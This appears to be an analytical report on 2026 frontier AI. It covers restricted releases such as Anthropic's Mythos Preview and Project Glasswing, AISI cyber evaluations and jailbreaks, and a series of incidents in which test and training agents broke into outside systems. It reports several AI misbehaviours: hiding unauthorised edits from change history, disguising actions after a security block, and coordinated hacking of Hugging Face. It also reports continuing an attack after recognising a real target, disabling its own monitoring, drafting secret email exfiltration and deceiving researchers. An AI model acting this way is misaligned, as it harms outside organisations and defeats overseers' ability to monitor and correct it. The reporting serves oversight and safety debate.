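Cotra's plan needs a warning that people outside the companies will believe. She would start with benchmark scores, which companies already publish when they release a model. She wants companies to report their highest internal score every three months, even without a release, unless they can guarantee that the gap between their internal and public models stays small.

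She doesn't think benchmarks are enough, because models reach the top of each one long before they could threaten the world. She would therefore like to see:

- the share of code changes that AI has both mostly written and mostly reviewed;
- the results of any internal trials in which some teams get a new model earlier than others;
- how much faster staff think they work, despite the weakness of such surveys;
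- whether the company is making research discoveries faster than before;
- the most worrying cases of misbehaviour, such as a model that lied about something important and covered up the logs.

The first of these is more informative than the percentages that companies announce. If AI writes 90 percent of the code but a person reads every line, the work can go only as fast as people can review it. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck, and that an automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic's own analysis found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Anthropic's 80 percent figure does not measure how many changes are merged without a person reading them.

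Most proposals for mandatory disclosure would send the sensitive details to governments. Cotra thought this was better than nothing but preferred publication, because a government office with ten or even fifty people would struggle to interpret the data quickly and then persuade everyone else. She wanted known sceptics to examine the numbers in public and change their minds if the evidence was good enough.

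She also saw that companies would resist, because revealing fast progress invites others to copy it and revealing slow progress may drive investors away. Pooling the data through a third party would not hide much, since there are so few companies that people could guess which data came from which. Anthropic's September post and the access it gave METR came closer to meeting her list than anything before them. But when METR found out how quickly the company was making discoveries, and why, Anthropic kept most of the evidence to itself, giving her first reason, that others could copy it.

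## Claude Mythos Preview and the return of restricted release in 2026

Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it on 7 April 2026. Outside the company, Anthropic gave access only to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix security flaws before attackers had an equally good tool. It was the first time Anthropic had published a system card for a model without putting the model on general sale.

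### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because of its skill in cybersecurity, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). In tests, the model found zero-days, flaws unknown to a program's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. It also wrote exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that Anthropic's researchers worried most that the model could combine several small flaws into a complete attack.

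Anthropic had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model, to turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (Willison, 2026). The test was easier than attacking a real browser. In the version Anthropic described in the system card, the engine ran without the barrier that normally confines a web page's code, and nearly every success used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. But Mythos Preview still beat its predecessors when Anthropic removed those two flaws.

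Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restricted release. The company judged that the catastrophic risks the policy covers were still low, so it could have released the model publicly without breaking its own rules.

Anthropic also spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment before opening an early version to wide internal use on 24 February, the first time it had done such a review. A year earlier, METR had asked companies to test models before internal use. A day is a short time for a review, though, and some early versions behaved badly in internal testing. One found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then kept the edits out of the change history. Anthropic found no clear case of such concealment in the final version.

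Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment risk, because people give a more capable model harder work and watch it less closely. Withholding the model from the public did little to reduce that risk, since Anthropic's own engineers were giving it that harder work.

### What the partners did with it

Anthropic named the partner programme Project Glasswing. *Claude Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million worth of free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

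The terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic expected them to search their own code for flaws, test finished programs without looking at the source code, and stage attacks on their own systems. Automatic monitoring checked for misuse but did not block anything, because defenders often have to do the same things as attackers.

By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The slow part was now confirming each flaw, telling the software's maintainers, writing a fix and getting it installed. Some maintainers were already struggling when Glasswing began. Willison quoted Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, as saying that he spent hours a day on security reports and that many of the new ones were really good. Anthropic's June announcement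 gave no figure for how many of the flaws the partners had fixed, so the count is a poor guide to how much security had improved.

In the same announcement, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. They included suppliers of power, water and health care, few of which were in the first group.

### What the UK's AI Security Institute measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. The main test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished it before, and the next best, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

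The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The simulation was also easier than a real attack on a well-run company. AISI gave the model access to the network and told it to attack, nobody defended the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small and weakly defended systems without help, but could not say whether it would get into well-defended ones.

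The model failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary computers there and never really reached the industrial part. Its results were still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit, so an attacker with more money might do better.

Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts in May 2026, and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on the 32-step attack could be chance, but no model had finished the industrial simulation before.

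### How closely this follows the 2022 plan

Project Glasswing puts into practice Karnofsky's idea of using the first trustworthy AI systems to find and patch security holes. Karnofsky was thinking of attacks by misaligned AI, while Anthropic was mainly worried about human attackers, but patching a server makes it harder for either to break into.

Karnofsky's plan and the Mythos Preview release differ more on publicity. Karnofsky wanted careful companies to keep exciting capabilities quiet, whereas Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages and technical posts about what the model could do. Organisations outside the programme needed to know that they should prepare, but publishing this material also showed competitors that such a model was possible and how well it performed.

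They differ most on time. Magma had a lead of at least six months, and Anthropic could not count on anything like that.

### The lead in weeks

A restriction helps defenders from the day they get the model until the day attackers can use something about as good. Attackers might get it from the same company's public release, from a competitor, from a model that anyone can download, or by stealing access. Whichever comes first ends the lead:

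lead = earliest date on which attackers get comparable ability − date on which defenders get the model

Anthropic could choose only the date of its own release.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public later the same month, so Glasswing's partners had a head start of at most a little over three weeks. GPT-5.5 could also complete AISI's 32-step attack. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), it was about as capable of carrying out a cyberattack as Mythos Preview, or slightly worse.

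Three weeks is the shortest reasonable estimate, because OpenAI did not offer all of GPT-5.5's capabilities to everyone. The model was supposed to refuse dangerous cyber requests except from people OpenAI had vetted. This protection depended on the model's refusals, and AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round a model's safeguards for nearly any request. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its outside testers had confirmed this, but AISI was unable to check the final version properly. A skilled attacker may therefore have had to wait only three weeks, and a less skilled one longer.

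Anthropic released its own public version, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Fable 5 also had safeguards against misuse for hacking.

Downloadable models set a firmer limit, because their users can remove the safeguards. In April the Chinese company DeepSeek said that V4, its new downloadable model, was three to six months behind the leading ones. If its hacking ability lags by the same amount, anyone could have had a model equal to Mythos Preview between early July and early October, 13 to 26 weeks after Mythos Preview was announced. These dates are projected from DeepSeek's own estimate of V4's general performance. In June, Anthropic forecast a slower spread, expecting many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without adequate safeguards.

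On these figures, Glasswing gave defenders a lead of between three weeks and six months. Keeping Mythos Preview restricted for two years would not have lengthened that lead, because OpenAI and DeepSeek would have ended it anyway. Holding a model back protects hardly anybody after a competitor's release, as Anthropic had concluded about the first Claude once ChatGPT was out.

A competitor was likely to follow quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than even the faster trend predicted, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Because the two companies made the same jump within weeks of each other, the cause was probably progress across the field rather than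 a secret one of them could have kept.

Anthropic kept some of its advantage, since the version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in May outperformed GPT-5.5. But an attacker only needs a model good enough to get into the target.

Restricted access can also fail. Reports in April described unauthorised use of Mythos Preview through an outside vendor. SingerLewak's *Anthropic’s Mythos Preview* (2026) noted that, by the end of that month, Anthropic had not named the vendor or explained exactly what went wrong.

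How much a few weeks help depends on the software. Most browsers update themselves within days of a fix, so three weeks could protect many people. Machines in a hospital or a power station may go unpatched for months, so even the longest estimate could be too short for them.

### Fable 5 and the government's order

Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model available to the public, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Anthropic released the same model with fewer safeguards to vetted organisations, under the name Mythos 5. If a Fable 5 user asks for certain kinds of help with cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

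A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not yet have safeguards strong and precise enough to give everyone Mythos-level cyber capabilities, and that it knew of no other developer that did. Releasing Fable 5 did not quite contradict this, because Anthropic used filters to withhold the model's hacking ability, though they were so imprecise that many users complained.

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5.

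In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that this jailbreak was trivial. It consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and it had exposed only minor ones that GPT-5.5 and other public models could also find. Testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had never promised perfect protection, which it thought no company could offer. It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to find, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to detect the ones that worked. Anthropic said that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no leading company could release anything new.

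This is one side's account. The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations.

On 9 November Anthropic again released two versions of a single model: Fable 5.2 for all users, and Mythos 5.2 for organisations that apply and pass a check (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mythos 5.2 costs 8 dollars per million input tokens (a token is a few characters of text) and 40 dollars per million output tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's price.

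The filters also blocked about 55 percent fewer requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing, and the company says the safeguards are equally robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Business customers who have not passed the check can still use Mythos 5.2 indirectly, through a product that scans their code for flaws.

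Security teams can now also apply for advanced cyber functions on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic had restricted a whole model in April, but by November it was restricting a set of abilities shared by several of its models.

### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI split access to GPT-6 Astra in much the same way. On 1 September, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of the two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework. Two days later it began giving selected organisations access and said in its launch announcement that paying ChatGPT users and developers would follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most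 powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The public was therefore due to get most of Astra's capabilities within days, though OpenAI shelved the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, later that month. The division seems to have lasted here too, since Anthropic's November comparison of leading models used Astra's scores for most subjects but those of a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, for a cybersecurity test.

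Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first gave it only to a very limited group working on cyber defence. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that Google would widen access once it was satisfied that the model was robust enough. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that paying developers and AI Ultra subscribers would get access next, but that Google gave no date for a general launch.

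After a 13-day wait, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, as Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Consumers who subscribe to the Ultra plan or the Pro plan below it can use Argon in the Gemini app and in Google's search engine, according to *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders* (Oberoi, 2026).

| Model | First restricted access | Public access | Time between |
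|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | 7 April | 9 June | 9 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Within days, by OpenAI's plan | Days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 13 October | 13 days |

Google's thirteen-day restricted period was long enough for a security team to run the model over its most important code, but not to fix everything the model found. It looks more like a last round of testing than a serious head start for defenders. Other companies were already selling strong models by then, so Google had less to gain by waiting than Anthropic had in April.

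### Who gets protected, and who decides

The best argument for restricted release is that its benefits spread far beyond the chosen organisations. When a Project Glasswing participant such as the Linux Foundation or Apple fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, worked with Anthropic through 2026. In an endorsement quoted by Help Net Security, Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said that each round with a new Claude model had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. He also said that Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as much as Mythos 5.1, so Firefox still had many flaws left.

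Willison noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to attract attention to it. He still thought Anthropic's caution was justified, partly because maintainers with no commercial interest had begun reporting a sudden rise in the quality of AI-written bug reports. Willison, who was not one of the chosen partners, thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

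But attackers target code that only one organisation runs as well as shared software, and a bank or ministry can search its own code with Mythos Preview only if Anthropic gives it access. Transformer reported in April that central banks and intelligence agencies outside the United States feared they were at a disadvantage because access had gone mainly to American organisations. The choice of American recipients also looked odd, since the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, reportedly had the model, while CISA, which helps protect American infrastructure from cyberattack, reportedly did not.

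Anthropic responded by expanding the programme, and the June group was more international. The company also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would probably need the most advanced tools. By then it had admitted roughly 200, at most about one in a thousand of that number.

Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, objected to companies making such decisions at all. He was criticizing OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5.5, which the public had to accept on the company's word, and he said nothing would stop Anthropic from doing the same. Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases if they follow a fair and transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts, but it complained that the June order met none of these conditions. The order took the decision away from a company but left outsiders no better able to judge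 whether the decision was right.

Outsiders also struggle to check how dangerous a withheld model is. Researchers keep security flaws secret until they are fixed, so in April the public could not see much of the evidence for Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview. Altman called such claims "fear-based marketing" and compared them to announcing a bomb and then selling bomb shelters. He ran a competing company, which restricted Astra's cyber abilities for similar reasons less than five months later, but a company does have a conflict of interest when it warns of a danger and sells protection against it.

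Outsiders can check some of the evidence, however. An Anthropic researcher had described a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that let anyone crash a server by sending it a few pieces of data. Willison found a matching fix from 25 March in OpenBSD's public records, and the surrounding code was as old as the researcher had said. AISI's tests are stronger evidence because AISI designed them and also reported the model's failures.

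Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes a different argument made by sceptics. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is evidence against predictions of disaster within weeks of such a release. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic could safely have released Mythos Preview in April, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards that stopped at least some attackers, and victims may not discover a break-in for months.

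The restriction also gave Anthropic an advantage unrelated to defence. Partners could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, while Anthropic's own staff used it for everyday research and engineering. For 15 weeks, from 24 February until Fable 5 came out on 9 June, the company had general use of a model far better than anything it sold. Stix and colleagues had warned in 2025 that companies might keep their best models for their own research. Anthropic gave a different reason for withholding this one, and it released Fable 5 once it had safeguards it was willing to rely on. However, a company in this position benefits from the delay and also decides when its safeguards are good enough to end it.

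## The 2026 incidents in companies' own testing and training, and the pauses that followed

Researchers at METR and Apollo argued in 2025 that a model can harm outsiders before its release. During 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' systems while the companies were testing or training them. No customer had asked for these break-ins. The first disclosure, in July, described a milder incident involving a model that OpenAI's own staff were using.

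### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. On 20 July, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company reported that it had given staff limited access to the model and then withdrawn it because the model had misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not covered.

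Earlier models usually stopped when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI told it to post its results on a public benchmark only in the company's Slack. The benchmark's instructions called for posting results publicly on GitHub, and the model spent an hour finding a way to do so. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other participants had already copied the method. In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions submitted by other systems, and disguised what it was doing after a security check blocked it. The known harm was small and fell mostly on OpenAI, which gave away a research result.

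OpenAI made four changes before it restored access:

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions.
- It added a monitor that follows a whole session, since a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

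OpenAI then reran some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop. It timed out before it could run, so the mild result was partly luck.

OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it told the public about any of this. It said the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". Altman used that argument for public releases in 2023, but this time OpenAI started with a small, monitored group of employees, which is much closer to what Karnofsky wanted from Magma.

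### The break-in at Hugging Face

On the day OpenAI published that account, its investigators linked other OpenAI agents to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know who was responsible when it reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July.

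OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI was testing the model's hacking ability on 898 tasks, in each of which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22 percent of the test, but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

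OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and offline, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then looked for solutions on other companies' computers. Roughly 700 agents took part, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. Many already had the answer they needed, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring to check how they had found it. The scoring did not check this, so they gained nothing from days of hacking. Some agents refused to join in. One hesitated because the attack was probably unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent told it to.

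The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data and credentials. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) counted four affected services besides Hugging Face. Inside OpenAI, the agents gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI said its own customers' data was not affected.

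OpenAI disclosed the incident ten days after the main intrusion began and two days after its own security alarm. The trouble had started in May, and late that month one team noticed that an agent was exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, other staff dealt with an outage caused by the agents but didn't understand the message traffic. The hacking tests then resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several chances to act.

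OpenAI's customers were using better protected models than its own testers were. The company later found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely in the same test. Testers have a reason to remove some protections when measuring what a model can do. But OpenAI also had not applied its monitoring of the models' written reasoning to this test, even though monitoring alone would not necessarily have changed the score. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

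OpenAI also found a cause in training. During a run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly cheated by probing the systems around them, and training rewarded some of the cheating. Cotra had warned in 2022 that training could reward cheating in this way. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they were trying to take power, as she had feared.

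OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and strengthened the barriers around its test environments. It began training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. It now monitors all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Staff who receive a top-priority alert should stop the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's August post on the new rules, estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers.

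### Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into three real organisations. The incidents involved six runs, about one in 23,500, so a brief check of the records would probably have missed them.

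Claude's task in the tests was to attack fictional companies. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model each caused one incident.

Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real but continued anyway. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One of them belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to extend its attack. Mythos 5 had reasoned early on that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but it then persuaded itself that everything was a simulation. The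 research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were doing a task it had set and it had misinformed them about their surroundings. That is a fair description of how the incidents began, but a weaker excuse for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising the mistake. Anthropic noted that the newest model behaved best, but warned against inferring a trend from three uncontrolled cases.

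Anthropic found the incidents within two days of starting its review. Three days later it told the two affected organisations it could reach, and three days after that it published its report. But the earliest incident had happened in April, and neither organisation had noticed anything. Anthropic promised to monitor its tests more closely and check outside suppliers more strictly.

Irregular's environment was also involved when a Meta model broke into another company's systems and changed them. Meta confirmed this in August, after The Information reported it, and blamed a misconfiguration that gave the model internet access. On 18 September Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google disclosed this after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal.

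### The Australian health portal and OpenAI's wider review

According to Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI agents had gained unauthorised access to a national health data portal in June 2026. OpenAI probably described the same event in an entry it added to its public list of incidents in October. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* reports that in the listed incident, an internal model downloaded 24 years of data about hospital beds from a government website after the site had refused its request. The data may not have included anything about patients, but OpenAI classed the incident as critical.

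Another AI model graded the work. It did not consistently flag the unauthorised access, and it even marked some of the answers correct. Training on such grades can teach a model to repeat the behaviour. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, had suggested in September that OpenAI's agents had learned to cheat this way.

| Incident | Release status of the model | Stage | Who suffered harm | Time until disclosure |
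|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Internal only | Internal use and testing | Mainly OpenAI | Several weeks or more |
| Hugging Face | Mainly an internal research model | Testing | Hugging Face and other online services | 10 days |
| Anthropic's three breaches | One public, one restricted and one internal model | Testing | Three organisations | At least three months for the earliest |
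| Australian health portal | Probably internal | Probably training or testing | A government health service | About four months, if the October entry is the same case |

OpenAI's list had grown to 19 incidents by mid-October. Most had happened in May or June, and the company found or published them months later. In one, a model found somebody's cryptocurrency wallet and made a purchase with it. In another, a model that had been asked for public information downloaded 147,451 rows of an organisation's private data and did not mention it.

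By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations and was searching about 50 petabytes of records for further cases, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). It still considered the Hugging Face incident the worst. Many of the others were minor. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found unauthorised test edits that readers never saw. It also found millions of automated requests that may have contributed to an outage in May, according to Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026). Selena Deckelmann, the foundation's head of product and technology, said OpenAI could not simply call its agents unpredictable and had to accept responsibility for preventing such risks.

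One case did affect ChatGPT's users. Agents in a research environment took 53 user-uploaded images that OpenAI was using for training and copied them to outside websites. OpenAI could not notify the users because it had removed the details linking the images to their accounts. A company that trains on its customers' material can therefore expose that material through a model the customers have never used.

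### What the companies paused

The companies stopped different kinds of work at different times, and "pause" often meant less than the headlines suggested.

| Company | What it stopped | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All cybersecurity tests | From 23 July |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
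| Anthropic | Its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| Anthropic | The first stage of training for its next model | November to at least January |

OpenAI's summer pause followed the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Smaller training runs continued, but OpenAI stopped many research jobs that could run code or reach the internet, and restarted them one at a time. It said the work had caused great cost and delay. *Path to Astra*, the company's September post, gives the restart date of its largest run.

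Anthropic described its suspension of training environments in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also records organisational changes at the company.

On September 20, an internal OpenAI research model got limited internet access from an environment that should have prevented it, and a kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI announced a wider pause in training on September 25, hours after disclosing that other agents had acted beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

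OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had ended that pause. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October. *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that OpenAI had moved training into offline environments and set teams of its own agents to try to escape. The agents found several ways out, which the company closed. In Cotra's scenario, Magma trains Alex in much the same way, but OpenAI did not make the change until months after its agents had first got online.

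OpenAI alone decided that the new safeguards were good enough. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

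Problems continued after the restart. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two October incidents in which agents doing routine programming weakened the monitoring of their own work. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an outsider, though it never ran them. These cases did much less damage than the summer incidents, and OpenAI reported them within weeks.

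### The release that OpenAI cancelled

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar's summary, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done.

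This cancellation is the clearest case in 2026 of a company withholding a finished improvement because of how the model behaved. But the delay was short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation became known and two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI promoted the new model for complex professional work and claimed that it beat Anthropic's best Fable model on one benchmark at a fraction of the cost.

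The September training pause did not stop public releases either. According to Gangwar, OpenAI launched two other new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week before the cancellation, which was during the pause. Customers were getting new models while OpenAI's researchers could not train or freely use the most capable ones. The 2022 plans instead had staff using the best model while the public waited.

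### Whether internal use is the safer choice

A cautious developer expects faults and wants to find them before millions of people have the model. Some events in 2026 fit that plan. OpenAI cut off the long-running model while only a few employees had it. It never sold the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, and it withheld GPT-6.1 because of its own tests. Public release would also have given these models to people who wanted to attack somebody. Ordinary chatbot customers might never have given a model the impossible hacking tasks that triggered the July attack.

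But a fault found before release may already have done harm. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Anthropic discovered its breaches only because OpenAI's case prompted it to look. Keeping a model from the public protects the company's customers, but not outsiders whose servers the model can reach during a test.

The incidents are therefore strong evidence against treating internal use as safe by default, but much weaker evidence against the 2022 plans, which did not treat it that way. Karnofsky's Magma takes precautions in training that go well beyond what its products need. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was doing the reverse in one important respect, because its products had safeguards that its hacking tests lacked. People outside the company were not in a position to complain about an unmonitored test until it led to a break-in on their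 computers.

OpenAI could have used ChatGPT's monitoring in its own tests without selling the research model, so the incidents do not show that releasing the models sooner would have been safer.

### The argument over slowing down

The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the Hugging Face attack a significant loss of control and warned that something similar could happen in financial markets. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, which reported his remarks in November, added that AI companies often call for a slower pace but never seem to slow down themselves. This criticism was too harsh on OpenAI, which had stopped training twice, though its longest complete halt lasted 11 days.

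In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He worried about models that help build their own successors, and researchers, including some Anthropic employees, were warning that people could lose control of that process. Altman agreed that companies needed to pace their work. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety had not improved enough by January.

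Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new leading model to make later ones more capable. It may use the model for safety work sooner, according to *Anthropic bremst*, a German report on the essay. This is close to Karnofsky's order of priorities, but the wait is short. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to wide internal use on 24 February, so the rule would have delayed its use for building stronger models until 10 March. Anthropic could still have used it for that purpose for 13 weeks before the public got Fable 5. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributed the difference to competition and investor pressure.

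Still, Anthropic delayed without waiting for its competitors to do the same, nine months after it had dropped its promise to delay on its own. Eleven days before the essay, it had completed a share sale that raised 81 billion dollars, so investors' money could pay for the delay, at least for a while.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). His example shows that a company can delay a model without an agreement. It is less reassuring about companies' tests, because a company cannot delay a model over a danger it has not noticed, and four companies had failed to notice that their models were online.

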